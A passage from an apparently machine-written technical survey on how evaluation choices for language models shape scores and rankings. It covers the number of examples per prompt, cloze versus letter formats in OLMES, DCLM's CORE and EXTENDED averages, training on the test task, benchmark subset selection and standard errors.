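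The effect of these differences depends on the model. *CART* (2026), a paper on a design that reuses layers, tests its largest model with zero and five examples. This model is still close to chance on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. With five examples, its HellaSwag score rose from 28.04% to 28.36%, and its ARC-Challenge score rose from 21.84% to 23.04%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The ARC-Challenge gain is about 14 of 1,172 questions, which could easily be luck. The researchers did not try examples on their smaller models because those models were already near chance.

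Stronger models gain more from added examples. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores, which can be combined with their own to compare three models of about 7 billion parameters as the number of examples rises from zero to 25. All the scores below use the cloze format and are normalized by the number of characters in the answer.

| Model | 0 examples (Llama 2 paper) | 5 examples (OLMES tests) | 25 examples (leaderboard) |
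|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 42.6 | 46.3 | 47.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 42.4 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |

On average, the first five examples added about 5 points and the next 20 added 1. The three sources used different software and examples, so shot count may not explain all of the change. But the pattern is consistent with the reason Gu and colleagues gave for stopping at five, that more examples rarely make a meaningful difference and take more compute.

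That default is reasonable, though it will not suit every model and task. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested four model families on datasets that ask whether one text follows from another or answers a question. The best number of examples ranged from 2 to 15, and was 10 or 15 in most cases. Mistral did best with 2 on SciTail, a science dataset, and 10 on MNLI, while Gemma 2 did best with 10 and 15, respectively. Small random differences can decide which of several numbers scores best, so the exact figures are less informative than the overall preference for more examples.

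Small models can gain more from examples than large ones. *M3KE* (2023), a Chinese exam benchmark, reports that the smaller the pretrained model, the more it gained from five examples. A 130-billion-parameter model did significantly worse with them. Without examples, the prompt only instructed the model to choose A, B, C or D. A small base model is unlikely to follow that instruction reliably, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing that the answer should be a letter.

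Examples can help one model more than another, which matters when comparing models. Kapl and colleagues trained three variants of a 3-billion-parameter design on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a standard model. The second, a "depth-grown" model, began with few layers and duplicated some of them during training. The third, a looped model, passed text through a block of layers twice. On GSM8K, the looped model beat the standard one at every shot count, but its lead had almost disappeared at eight examples, while the depth-grown model's lead had widened to about 7 points.

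The depth-grown model's results on ordinary text suggest why. It predicted the early part of a document worse than the standard model did, caught up after about 1,000 tokens and did better from then on. A longer prompt therefore favors it. Tests with zero and eight examples give different weight to learning from context, so neither is neutral here. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so the exact gaps might differ if they repeated the training.

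Databricks chose a separate shot count for some tasks because whether scores rose or fell could depend on it, as on StrategyQA. DCLM includes HellaSwag at two shot counts. This would be more informative on a task like BoolQ, where a difference between scores with zero and ten examples could show whether the model lacks the ability or is only unfamiliar with the format.

### How OLMES fixes the details

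OLMES is the most fully documented attempt to settle all these choices at once. Gu and colleagues developed it because published scores for the same model on the same task often differ. Llama 2 7B's score on ARC-Challenge ranges from 43.2% to 53.7% across six sources. Falcon-7B scores slightly higher than MPT-7B in one source (47.9% to 47.7%) and slightly lower in another (42.4% to 42.6%).

OLMES specifies the exact wording and punctuation of the prompts for ten multiple-choice tasks, and uses the same five hand-picked examples for every model. Most prompts begin with "Question:" and end with "Answer:". In the cloze format, HellaSwag and Winogrande omit these words, so the model only has to continue ordinary text. In the letter format, OLMES puts a space before each letter in the list so that the "B" in the list and the "B" in the answer are the same token. Many tokenisers encode a letter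 differently at the start of a line than after a space.

OLMES also assigns each task a rule for correcting the probabilities in the cloze format:

| Correction | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | BoolQ, Winogrande | BoolQ's answers are single tokens, and Winogrande scores the same words in every context |
| Divide by characters | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA, MMLU | it gives the best or nearly the best scores for little compute |
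| Subtract the answer's log-probability without the question | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | the answers often contain unusual words, such as "whirlpool bath" where "bathtub" would be more common |

The wrong rule can lower a small model's score by several points. Pythia-1B scores 26.1% on ARC-Challenge with no correction and 31.4% with the correction OLMES prescribes. On ARC-Easy, the same correction would lower its score from 63.4% to 56.5%. A rule can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters raises Pythia-1B's score on BoolQ from 56.6% to 61.1%, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no" and is the more common answer. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger number brings them closer to zero, which favours "yes". Gu and colleagues rejected this rule for BoolQ even though it gave several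 models higher scores.

The correction for common wording can also change the gap between models. With five examples and scores divided by character count, Falcon-7B leads MPT-7B on ARC-Challenge by 1.1 points. The correction raises Falcon-7B's score and lowers MPT-7B's, so the lead grows to 4 points. Across the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, their rules lost an average of at most 1.1 points on any task compared with the best possible choice for each model, though the loss for a single model reached 4.7 points.

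Smaller changes had little effect. Gu and colleagues tested five models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA after changing the punctuation and wording of the prompts, replacing three of the five examples, and doing both together. The original score usually differed from the average of all four versions by less than a point, and never by more than 1.4 points. These differences are somewhat understated because the average includes the original score. Pythia-1B's four scores on OpenBookQA ranged from 37.6% to 40.4%, which is still a small spread for a test of 500 questions. With five balanced examples and a natural prompt, the exact wording seems to matter much less than the format.

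### Cloze or letters

OLMES runs every task in both the cloze and the letter format and keeps the better score for each model. The table gives scores for five of Gu and colleagues' models on three tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Guessing would score 25% on each task.

| Model | ARC-Easy, cloze | ARC-Easy, letters | MMLU, cloze | MMLU, letters | HellaSwag, cloze | HellaSwag, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
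| Pythia-1B | 63.4 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 48.0 | 23.6 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 75.3 | 69.6 | 37.1 | 40.4 | 70.3 | 52.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 78.9 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 80.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 92.4 | 51.1 | 66.6 | 81.8 | 63.8 |

OLMo-7B gets nearly four in five ARC-Easy questions right in the cloze format but does little better than chance when it has to answer with a letter. It has clearly learned much of the science but cannot connect the answer with its letter. Size alone does not determine when a model acquires this skill. StableLM2-1.6B has it with less than a quarter of OLMo-7B's parameters, and OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B, began to show it after about 400 billion tokens of training. Before then, OLMo-7B-0424's letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance while its cloze scores rose. Later, the cloze scores levelled off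 and the letter scores overtook them.

HellaSwag is an exception, because all five models do better in the cloze format. The task was designed around continuing a text, and listing the endings as options makes it less natural. Winogrande shows the same pattern. A suite that has models answer with option letters on every task would therefore understate even a strong model's ability on these two.

Solved examples cannot easily teach a model to answer in the letter format. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Challenge in this format with no examples, and Gu and colleagues did so with five. Llama 2 7B scored 42.8% without examples and 52.6% with them, and Mistral-7B went from 72.4% to 78.6%, but Falcon-7B only went from 25.9% to 27.2%. The two teams' prompts also differ in other ways, but this would hardly explain why Falcon-7B stayed near chance.

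Keeping the better of a model's cloze and multiple-choice scores is practical when models of very different strength appear in one table, because it avoids underrating either the weak models or the strong ones. But it also mixes two kinds of measurement. On the cloze average over all ten tasks, Llama 2 7B leads OLMo-7B-0424 by 68.8 to 68.0. Under the OLMES rule, OLMo-7B-0424 leads by 75.5 to 69.0, because it gains far more from seeing the options. The OLMES ranking is more relevant to someone choosing a model to answer exam questions. For someone comparing training data, switching formats can make a model's progress appear to jump when it learns to answer with letters, even if its knowledge is growing steadily.

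Developers of small models can avoid this by using one format throughout. Kapl and colleagues used the OLMES prompts and corrections but scored every task in the cloze format. Even their standard 360-million-parameter model reached 34.7% on MMLU, well above chance. If they had scored answer letters instead, they would probably have learned nothing from MMLU about a model of this size.

Mixing formats between models is much worse than using either one consistently. In Biderman and colleagues' zero-shot tests on ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B leads Llama 2 7B by 6.6 points in the cloze format and by 29.6 points in the letter format. Comparing Mistral-7B's letter score from one paper with Llama 2 7B's cloze score from another would give an apparent lead of 28.9 points. Confidence intervals would not reveal the mistake, because each interval covers only the uncertainty of a score within its own format.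 Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against copying scores from other papers unless the evaluation code is exactly the same.

### Two programs for scoring MMLU

Li and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring MMLU while developing DCLM. They ran the benchmark without examples in MosaicML's LLM Foundry, which scores only the answer letters, and in LightEval, a Hugging Face evaluation program that scores the full text of each answer.

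| Models | LLM Foundry (letters) | LightEval (full answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Models of about 1 billion parameters | around 0.25, or chance | above chance |
| Gemma-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

Scores from the two programs rose together overall, but each program was informative over a different range. Letter scores gave no information about the 1-billion-parameter models but differed by up to 6 points among the three larger models, which looked about equally good when scored on full answers.

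The format also affected a comparison between datasets. Li and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens, one from their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, and one from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models had similar MMLU scores in LightEval, but the DCLM model led by nearly 10 points in LLM Foundry. Its training data may have taught it more, in ways that become visible only when a model can compare the options, or it may have learned to handle answer letters sooner. Li and colleagues selected pages for DCLM-Baseline with a classifier they had trained to recognise text resembling instructions and answers to questions, and such pages could well help a model with the exam format. The MMLU scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

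Li and colleagues conclude that LightEval can be a good choice for smaller models and that LLM Foundry may give clearer results for larger ones. They tested only MMLU, so their results do not show at what model size to switch from one to the other on other tasks. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no such size for HellaSwag and Winogrande.

### Eight choices compared in Oslo

These comparisons mostly change one or two settings at a time. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of eight settings. They used 26 models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training data. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model, using 80 tasks in total across the four languages.

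The eight choices were:

- the number of examples, zero or five;
- one wording of the prompt or several, with the average or the highest score across wordings;
- how to rescale scores before averaging them, such as by subtracting the random baseline;
- a plain mean over tasks or a mean over category averages;
- the cloze format, the letter format or a hybrid that lists the options but scores their full text;
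- how to correct the probabilities for length or common wording;
- accuracy, the probability of the right answer, or its probability relative to the other options;
- for written answers, whether the model always takes the likeliest token or samples at random.

When the team ranked six Norwegian models under two setups, 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of -0.6 between the rankings. Both setups used five examples and the highest score across several wordings. Setup A used the cloze format, accuracy without length correction, scores rescaled from the random baseline, and category means. Setup B used the letter format, answer probability divided by character count, scores rescaled by their mean and spread, and task means. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under Setup A and last under Setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated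 text moved from the bottom under Setup A to the top under Setup B.

A developer could therefore have chosen opposite datasets from the same models. The example doesn't show how often this happens, and the set-ups differ in five ways, so the result cannot be attributed to any one difference. Setup B is also a poor combination for small models. A model that cannot match answers to letters will spread its probability across A, B, C and D, so the probability of the correct letter will mostly reflect the total probability the model gives to those four letters. Training on a dataset with many exam questions could raise that total without improving the model's answers.

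Qian and colleagues judged the set-ups by three of Hugging Face's criteria for selecting tasks: steady improvement, distance from chance and consistent ranking. They measured distance from chance relative to the noise across the last five checkpoints, and consistency over the second half of training. They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better, so a win rate of 50% means no advantage. There were 1,488 set-ups for multiple-choice tasks.

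| Choice | Option | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, 7B to 9B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Score | accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Format | cloze | 76% | 61% |
| Format | letters | 20% | 38% |
| Wording | a single prompt | 37% | 35% |

For the 2-billion-parameter models, prompts with five examples did better than prompts with none in 70% of the comparisons. Their clearest advantage on multiple-choice tasks was steadier improvement during training, which they showed in 84% of comparisons. The team could test written answers only in Norwegian. On those tasks, five examples always gave steadier improvement, but zero examples more often put the scores further above chance relative to the noise.

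Averaging over tasks did better 56% of the time and averaging over categories 44%, so the choice had little effect on these criteria. French was the exception, with category means doing better. This does not settle which average to use, because the criteria measure how well scores behave, not how much weight knowledge or reasoning should have.

Dividing by characters won only slightly more often than the alternatives, at 55%. Correcting for common wording often raised scores further above chance but made them rise less steadily. OLMES chose its corrections mainly for the accuracy they gave, so the Oslo results do not directly test its rules. They support its use of five examples and favour the cloze format for small models.

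The options with the best average results also worked reasonably well together. Qian and colleagues combined them into one set-up: five examples, the highest score across wordings, baseline rescaling, task means, the cloze format, answer probability and division by characters. It ranked sixth among the 264 set-ups available in every language, so a developer who used it would lose little by not testing every combination.

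### What changes with larger models

Qian and colleagues repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three multilingual models: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. These models were larger and much further along in training, having been trained on between 6 and 15 trillion tokens by their last checkpoints.

Five examples remained the better choice in all four languages, and using more than one prompt wording still helped. Accuracy improved most. Its win rate on steady improvement during training rose from 9% to 53%, while the win rate for answer probability fell from 92% to 44%. This fits the earlier evidence that answer probability is most useful while models are too weak to choose the right answer. The letter format also recovered, winning 71% of comparisons on ranking stability, up from 33%. The hybrid format did best in Norwegian.

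The results give developers reason to recheck the format and score as models grow, while keeping a few examples throughout. They do not support a switch at exactly 7 billion parameters. The larger models differ from the small ones in training length, data and design, and any of these could explain the changes. The three larger models also provide only three pairs to rank at each checkpoint. The team treats the differences between the two groups as suggestive.

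### What the Oslo criteria cannot settle

No one knows the correct ranking of the 26 models, so Qian and colleagues could not check which set-up identified the best training data. A score can rise smoothly and rank models consistently while measuring only a narrow ability. The team did not train larger models on the same datasets to see whether the small-scale rankings held.

The distance-from-chance criterion also gives answer probability a built-in advantage. The chance level for answer probability is set at zero, so a model can score above chance by giving some probability to all the options, without preferring the right one. That helps explain why answer probability won 95% of comparisons on this criterion for multiple-choice tasks. But answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on each of the other two criteria, so the advantage doesn't fully explain its results. The DataDecide experiments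 provide more direct support for using answer probability, because its values in small models often predicted which dataset would give larger models higher accuracy.

Taking the highest score across several prompt wordings similarly inflates results, because the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed their average, even if the model is guessing. At the first checkpoint, after only 2 billion tokens, the highest accuracy was already 3 points above the average. By the end of training the difference was 5.3 points, so more than half of it may have been there from the start. The average rose more steadily during training and is the safer choice for comparing models.

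Only the Norwegian and Finnish tasks allowed a comparison of the cloze and letter formats, and only the Norwegian tasks included the hybrid format. The team gave its three criteria equal weight, and a developer who cared mostly about stable rankings might choose differently where the criteria conflict. But for the 2-billion-parameter models, all three criteria favoured five examples, the cloze format and answer probability on multiple-choice tasks, so changing the weights would not alter those recommendations.

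## When core and extended averages rank models differently

DCLM reports both a CORE and an EXTENDED score for most of the models it compares, so its results show how often the choice of tasks changes which model ranks higher. The two averages nearly always agree when one model is clearly better than another, but they often disagree when the models are close.

### Four close models at 7 billion parameters

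Li and colleagues compare their largest model with ten others of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the ten, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI, score within 0.8 points of each other on CORE (all scores are multiplied by 100).

| Model | CORE | EXTENDED | Other 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 57.8 | 44.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3 | 57.6 | 46.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen-2 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-0.3 | 57.0 | 45.1 | 36.7 |

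Gemma ranks first on CORE and last on EXTENDED. Four of the six model pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of -0.33. In the two pairs that keep their order, Mistral ranks below Llama 3 and Qwen-2.

The last column does not appear in the paper but follows from the other two:

mean of the other 31 tasks = (53 × EXTENDED - 22 × CORE) / 31

Gemma's average on the 31 EXTENDED tasks outside CORE is (53 × 44.6 - 22 × 57.8) / 31 = 35.2. This calculation is valid only if every task has equal weight and EXTENDED includes all of CORE. Rounding in the published scores can shift the result by about 0.1.

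The four models' scores differ by up to 0.8 points on CORE and up to 10.3 points on the other 31 tasks. Their ranking on EXTENDED is therefore the same as their ranking on those 31 tasks, and their differences on CORE have almost no effect.

The lists agree much better across all 11 finished models in the comparison, which exclude four shorter training runs. Seven of the 55 pairs change order, for a tau of 0.75. All seven are among the 14 pairs separated by 2.2 points or less on CORE, so for close pairs in this group, CORE predicted the EXTENDED winner only half the time. The other 41 pairs are at least 2.9 points apart on CORE, and all keep their order.

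A model's rank can also depend on which version is scored. Li and colleagues' own model scores 57.1 on CORE and 45.4 on EXTENDED, ahead of Mistral on both and Gemma on EXTENDED. A copy of the DCLM Team's model card gives 56.1 and 43.6, which would put it behind all four models on both. The card probably describes the model before its last stage of training, which raised the number of tokens it could read at once from 2,048 to 8,192. The card lists the shorter limit, and its scores are close to the 56.0 and 43.7 that Li and colleagues report for the model before that stage.

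### Small models trained on different data

Reversals matter more when a developer uses the scores to choose a dataset. Li and colleagues' experiments include several reversals. In each row of the table, the first option scores higher on CORE and the second scores higher on EXTENDED.

| Parameters | Options compared | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | RedPajama / C4 | 15.4 / 13.1 | 7.6 / 8.0 |
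| 1.4 billion | trafilatura / resiliparse | 24.5 / 24.1 | 12.5 / 13.4 |
| 1.4 billion | AskLLM filter / no quality model | 28.6 / 27.5 | 14.3 / 14.6 |
| 6.9 billion | keep the best 10% of pages / best 15% | 41.0 / 39.8 | 21.4 / 21.5 |
| 6.9 billion | classifier uses word pairs / single words only | 41.0 / 40.0 | 21.4 / 22.1 |

Trafilatura and resiliparse are programs that extract the text from web pages. Li and colleagues considered their results similar and chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster, so the reversal didn't affect their choice. The result for AskLLM, which uses a lot of compute to have a language model judge whether each page is useful for training, would matter more in practice. AskLLM seems worth using when measured by CORE but slightly harmful when measured by EXTENDED.

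The last two rows compare settings for fastText, the simple classifier that selects pages for DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues kept the settings with the higher CORE scores. Choosing by EXTENDED would have meant keeping more pages and leaving out the word pairs, but the EXTENDED scores differed by only 0.1 and 0.7 points, respectively.

In most of the experiments, CORE and EXTENDED favour the same option. Li and colleagues trained models on five or six well-known datasets at each of four sizes. Of the 50 same-size pairs of datasets with both scores, eight are ranked differently by CORE and EXTENDED, and none of those eight is more than 2.3 points apart on CORE. This count excludes the 6.9-billion-parameter DCLM-Baseline model because the paper lists its EXTENDED score as 0.0. A real zero would require an average of about -32 on the 31 tasks outside CORE, so the value is almost certainly missing.

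The two averages also lead to the same choice in several practical decisions. The fastText filter beats all seven alternatives on both averages. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and other curated sources raises both averages for three web datasets and lowers both for DCLM-Baseline. In the test of three datasets under five training settings, only one of the 15 comparisons changes order between the two averages, and it is between C4 and RedPajama.

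Larger leads on CORE can reverse on EXTENDED when the models come from different developers. DCLM's long-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model leads Qwen2-1.5B on CORE, 45.2 to 42.1, but trails it on EXTENDED, 28.1 to 32.4. On the 31 tasks outside CORE, Qwen2-1.5B leads by about 25.5 to 16.0. Both reversals among the six small models compared here involve Qwen2-1.5B, so a lead of 2 or 3 points on CORE may not hold on EXTENDED for some models.

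### Why the two lists agree so often

Some of the agreement is automatic, because a lead on CORE carries over to EXTENDED in diluted form. The 1.4-billion-parameter filter experiments show how much difference this makes:

| Quality filter | CORE | EXTENDED | Other 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 30.2 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| None | 27.5 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

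The model trained on data selected by fastText leads the one trained without a quality filter by 2.7 points on CORE. That alone would put it 1.1 points ahead on EXTENDED, but it leads by only 0.8 because it does slightly worse on EXTENDED's other 31 tasks. Across all eight options that Li and colleagues tested, two of the 28 pairs change order between CORE and EXTENDED, while about nine change order between CORE and the other 31 tasks.

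A similar pattern appears at 6.9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained versions of the classifier to select different kinds of text. The version that selected text resembling instructions and simple explanations led to a CORE score of 41.0. Three versions that selected text resembling Wikipedia, web pages shared on Reddit, or a mix of these with books led to scores of 34.7 to 37.5. On the other 31 tasks, the four resulting models all averaged between 7.3 and 7.6, so the top model's lead on EXTENDED comes almost entirely from the CORE tasks.

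This is not evidence that the filter failed, because models of this size and training length score close to chance on many of the extra tasks. Those tasks are therefore a poor measure of the data. But EXTENDED should not be counted as independent evidence for the filter either. A developer who wants to know whether a CORE result holds more broadly should compare CORE with the tasks outside it.

Such a comparison can show differences that EXTENDED doesn't. In the experiment with five training settings, RedPajama beats C4 on CORE in all five, but C4 does better on the other 31 tasks in four of them, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This pattern is too consistent to ignore, but it doesn't seem to hold for larger models. RedPajama leads on both sets of tasks in the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

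### How far one task can move an average

If a model goes from chance to a perfect score on one task, CORE rises by 100/22, or 4.5 points, and EXTENDED rises by 100/53, or 1.9 points. A single task therefore affects CORE more than twice as much as EXTENDED.

Gemma's lead of 0.2 points over Llama 3 on CORE is equivalent to 4.4 centred points on one task. On BoolQ, where centring multiplies differences by 2.6, that is 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, or about 55 of the 3,270 questions. Mistral's lead of 0.5 over Gemma on EXTENDED is equivalent to 26.5 points on one task, such as solving 350 more of GSM8K's 1,319 maths problems. Models of similar size can differ by that much on GSM8K.

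The DCLM Team's model card lists its model's scores on all 53 tasks. The model gets 82% on ARC-Easy and 64% on MMLU with five examples, but only 2.5% on GSM8K. Solving half of the GSM8K problems would add 0.9 points to EXTENDED and nothing to CORE. On the six maths tasks where the model must write an answer, including simple arithmetic, it averages about 20%. Raising that average to 60% would add 4.6 points to EXTENDED and also leave CORE unchanged.

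### Where Qwen-2's lead comes from

Qwen-2's lead over Gemma on EXTENDED is 5.9 points, too large for any single task to explain. Li and colleagues give separate scores for only one task in their comparison, five-shot MMLU, on which Qwen-2 gets 71.9% and Gemma 64.3%. After centring, the difference is 10.1 points, which accounts for 0.2 points of the lead. If the difference on EXTENDED's other MMLU entry is similar, the two together account for 0.4 points.

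Mathematics is the obvious candidate to explain the rest of Qwen-2's lead, since eight of the tasks outside CORE are arithmetic or maths problems. For those eight tasks to account for all of it, Qwen-2 would have to beat Gemma on them by an average of about 37 points. That is possible, but the published comparison doesn't include the scores needed to check it.

GSM8K can't account for much of Qwen-2's lead over Gemma on EXTENDED. Li and colleagues describe a GSM8K score of 52.5% as comparable to Gemma's. If so, even a perfect score would put Qwen-2 only about 48 points ahead on that task, which would add 0.9 points to its lead on EXTENDED. Qwen-2 must also do better on several other tasks, but we can only guess which ones.

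### Training on material that resembles the tests

Developers may also have trained some models on text that resembles the tests outside CORE. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". A developer might add questions and answers to the training text, or choose the text by how much it raises benchmark scores. Unlike training on the test questions themselves, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

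They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained later, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. To allow for differences in training compute, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C - c) + θ × N

Here C is the training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

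They then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested it again. For multiple choice, this was about 100,000 questions from other datasets. For maths, it was about 600,000 problems. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter format | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, letter format | 12.0 | 1.4 |
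| HellaSwag, letter format | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze format | 0.1 | |
| HellaSwag, cloze format | 1.2 | |

The gaps after fine-tuning and those in the cloze format are not statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. Giving both groups the same further fine-tuning removed the difference.

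These results could help explain why CORE and EXTENDED rank models differently. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag account for three of CORE's 22 entries, and newer models had no clear advantage on them in the cloze format. Newer models did have a large advantage on MMLU and GSM8K, which are not in CORE. Training on the test task could therefore raise a model's EXTENDED average while leaving its CORE average almost unchanged.

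If Qwen-2's developers included instruction data in its training text, that might also explain its strength outside CORE, but this is conjecture without its task scores and details of its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, with Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of research models. Qwen 1.5's training text did include instruction data, and it did best on both MMLU and GSM8K for its compute. After fine-tuning, the three families followed similar trends.

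Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such training can affect the two lists differently. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model on another 80 billion tokens of instructions and answers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| EXTENDED | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| Other 31 tasks | 35.0 | 40.5 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| GSM8K | 2.1 | 52.5 |

The original model has the higher CORE average, but the tuned model has the higher EXTENDED average. GSM8K accounts for about a third of the rise in EXTENDED. That share is approximate because Li and colleagues report this GSM8K result with five solved examples, while EXTENDED uses three. The MMLU score fell, so most of the remaining gain must have come from other tasks.

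However, text that merely resembles instructions doesn't always have this effect. Li and colleagues used such text to train their page classifier, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the pages it selected improved on CORE but hardly changed on the other 31 tasks. Selecting web pages is a much weaker intervention than training directly on instructions and answers, and the model was trained on only 138 billion tokens.

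Whether a lead gained this way should count depends partly on the task. On MMLU, newer models led older ones by about 7 points in the letter format but only 0.8 in the cloze format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, without knowing much more for the same compute.

GSM8K is harder to interpret. A model that has practised word problems and can now solve new ones has learned some mathematics. Fine-tuning older models on 600,000 problems may have taught them what newer models already knew. Equal scores afterwards suggest that both groups can learn the skill, but they don't show that the original difference wasn't real. That difference matters to someone who plans to use a base model as it is, but it matters less to someone who will fine-tune the model on maths anyway, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same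 preparation before comparing them.

That preparation could also make some of EXTENDED's tasks more useful for small models. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² operations of training compute, roughly that of Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly that of Pythia-410M. A developer could then use exam questions to compare small models that had not learned the letter format from ordinary text. But the fine-tuned models' scores would not be comparable with published scores for base models.

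### Choosing tasks to preserve a full ranking

The DCLM team chose CORE for steady scores at small scale, not to reproduce EXTENDED's ranking. A short list of tasks could be built to reproduce that ranking, and *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tested several ways of doing so.

Their methods don't need results from the models being compared. They first represent each dataset as a set of numbers, such as its size and average text length, or an encoding of a short written description. One method, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the dataset least like any already chosen. Another method sorts the datasets into clusters and takes the most typical dataset from each.

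Gusev and Zaytsev then checked how closely the ranking from the chosen datasets matched the ranking from all of them. They ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, whereas CORE and EXTENDED average the scores. With ranks, a 50-point lead on GSM8K would count the same as a 1-point lead if no other model fell in between, so a task with widely spread scores would have less influence.

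The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the full ranking and rankings based on lists of 2 to 20 datasets. It also shows how many datasets a typical method needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, both on average and by a stricter standard that allows for unlucky samples.

| Field | Datasets | Models | Random choice | Best other method | Needed for 0.90 | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
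| Time series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 | 11 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15 | more than 20 |
| Text embedding | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 5 or 6 | 12 |

Careful selection helped in two fields, but random lists already did fairly well in both. For recommender systems, no method beat random choice on this measure. Gusev and Zaytsev attribute this to the dataset descriptions, which contained little information about how the models would rank.

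A short list of benchmarks can correlate highly with the full ranking and still put the wrong model first. In the text-embedding tests, farthest-first selection matched the full ranking better than random choice, but its mean reciprocal rank was lower, at about 0.44 against 0.64. This measure usually reflects how near the top a short list places the model that should come first. Choosing from clusters scored higher than both, at about 0.69. A developer who only wants to find the best dataset or model should therefore check directly whether the short list identifies it.

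None of the three fields involves language models that generate text. Text-embedding models, the closest case, turn passages into lists of numbers for tasks such as search and classification. Their rankings may be easier or harder to preserve than those of small base models.

These methods also assume that the full ranking is correct. Applying them to EXTENDED would mean trying to reproduce the effects of counting MMLU twice and of including tasks on which small models can only guess. A team would first have to decide which tasks belong in the full list for the model size it works with. It would then need scores on each of those tasks from many models, because it couldn't tell which tasks were safe to drop from the 11 pairs of averages in DCLM's large-model comparison alone.

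## How large a score difference must be to count

In Li and colleagues' experiments, several of the CORE leads that disappear on EXTENDED are between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Karpathy ran the same nanochat training command seven times in March 2026, with the same data and design, and the resulting models' CORE scores spanned 1.6 points. A lead of about a point can therefore arise by chance, so a developer needs a way to judge whether a particular lead did.

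Chance affects a suite average in three ways. The questions in a test are only a sample of the possible questions. A training run depends on random starting weights, the order of the text and tiny differences in hardware arithmetic. The solved examples in each prompt are usually drawn at random. More questions reduce the first kind of variation, more training runs reduce the second, and retesting the same model with newly drawn examples reduces the third.

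The choice of questions matters only for some claims. If a developer claims that Model A scores higher than Model B on CORE, other questions are irrelevant. But if the developer claims that A is better at commonsense reasoning, that should also hold on commonsense questions that CORE doesn't include.

### Chance in the choice of questions

Suppose a model has probability p of getting a question right. The variance of its score on one question is p(1 − p), and the variance of its average over n independent questions is p(1 − p)/n. Centring then divides the score by 1 − b, where b is the random baseline, so the error grows by the same factor:

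standard error of centred accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − b)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of that score. The table applies the formula to a small task and a large one, using the scores of sampathchanda's 560-million-parameter model.

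| | COPA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 10,042 |
| Random baseline | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.445 |
| Standard error of accuracy | 0.048 | 0.0050 |
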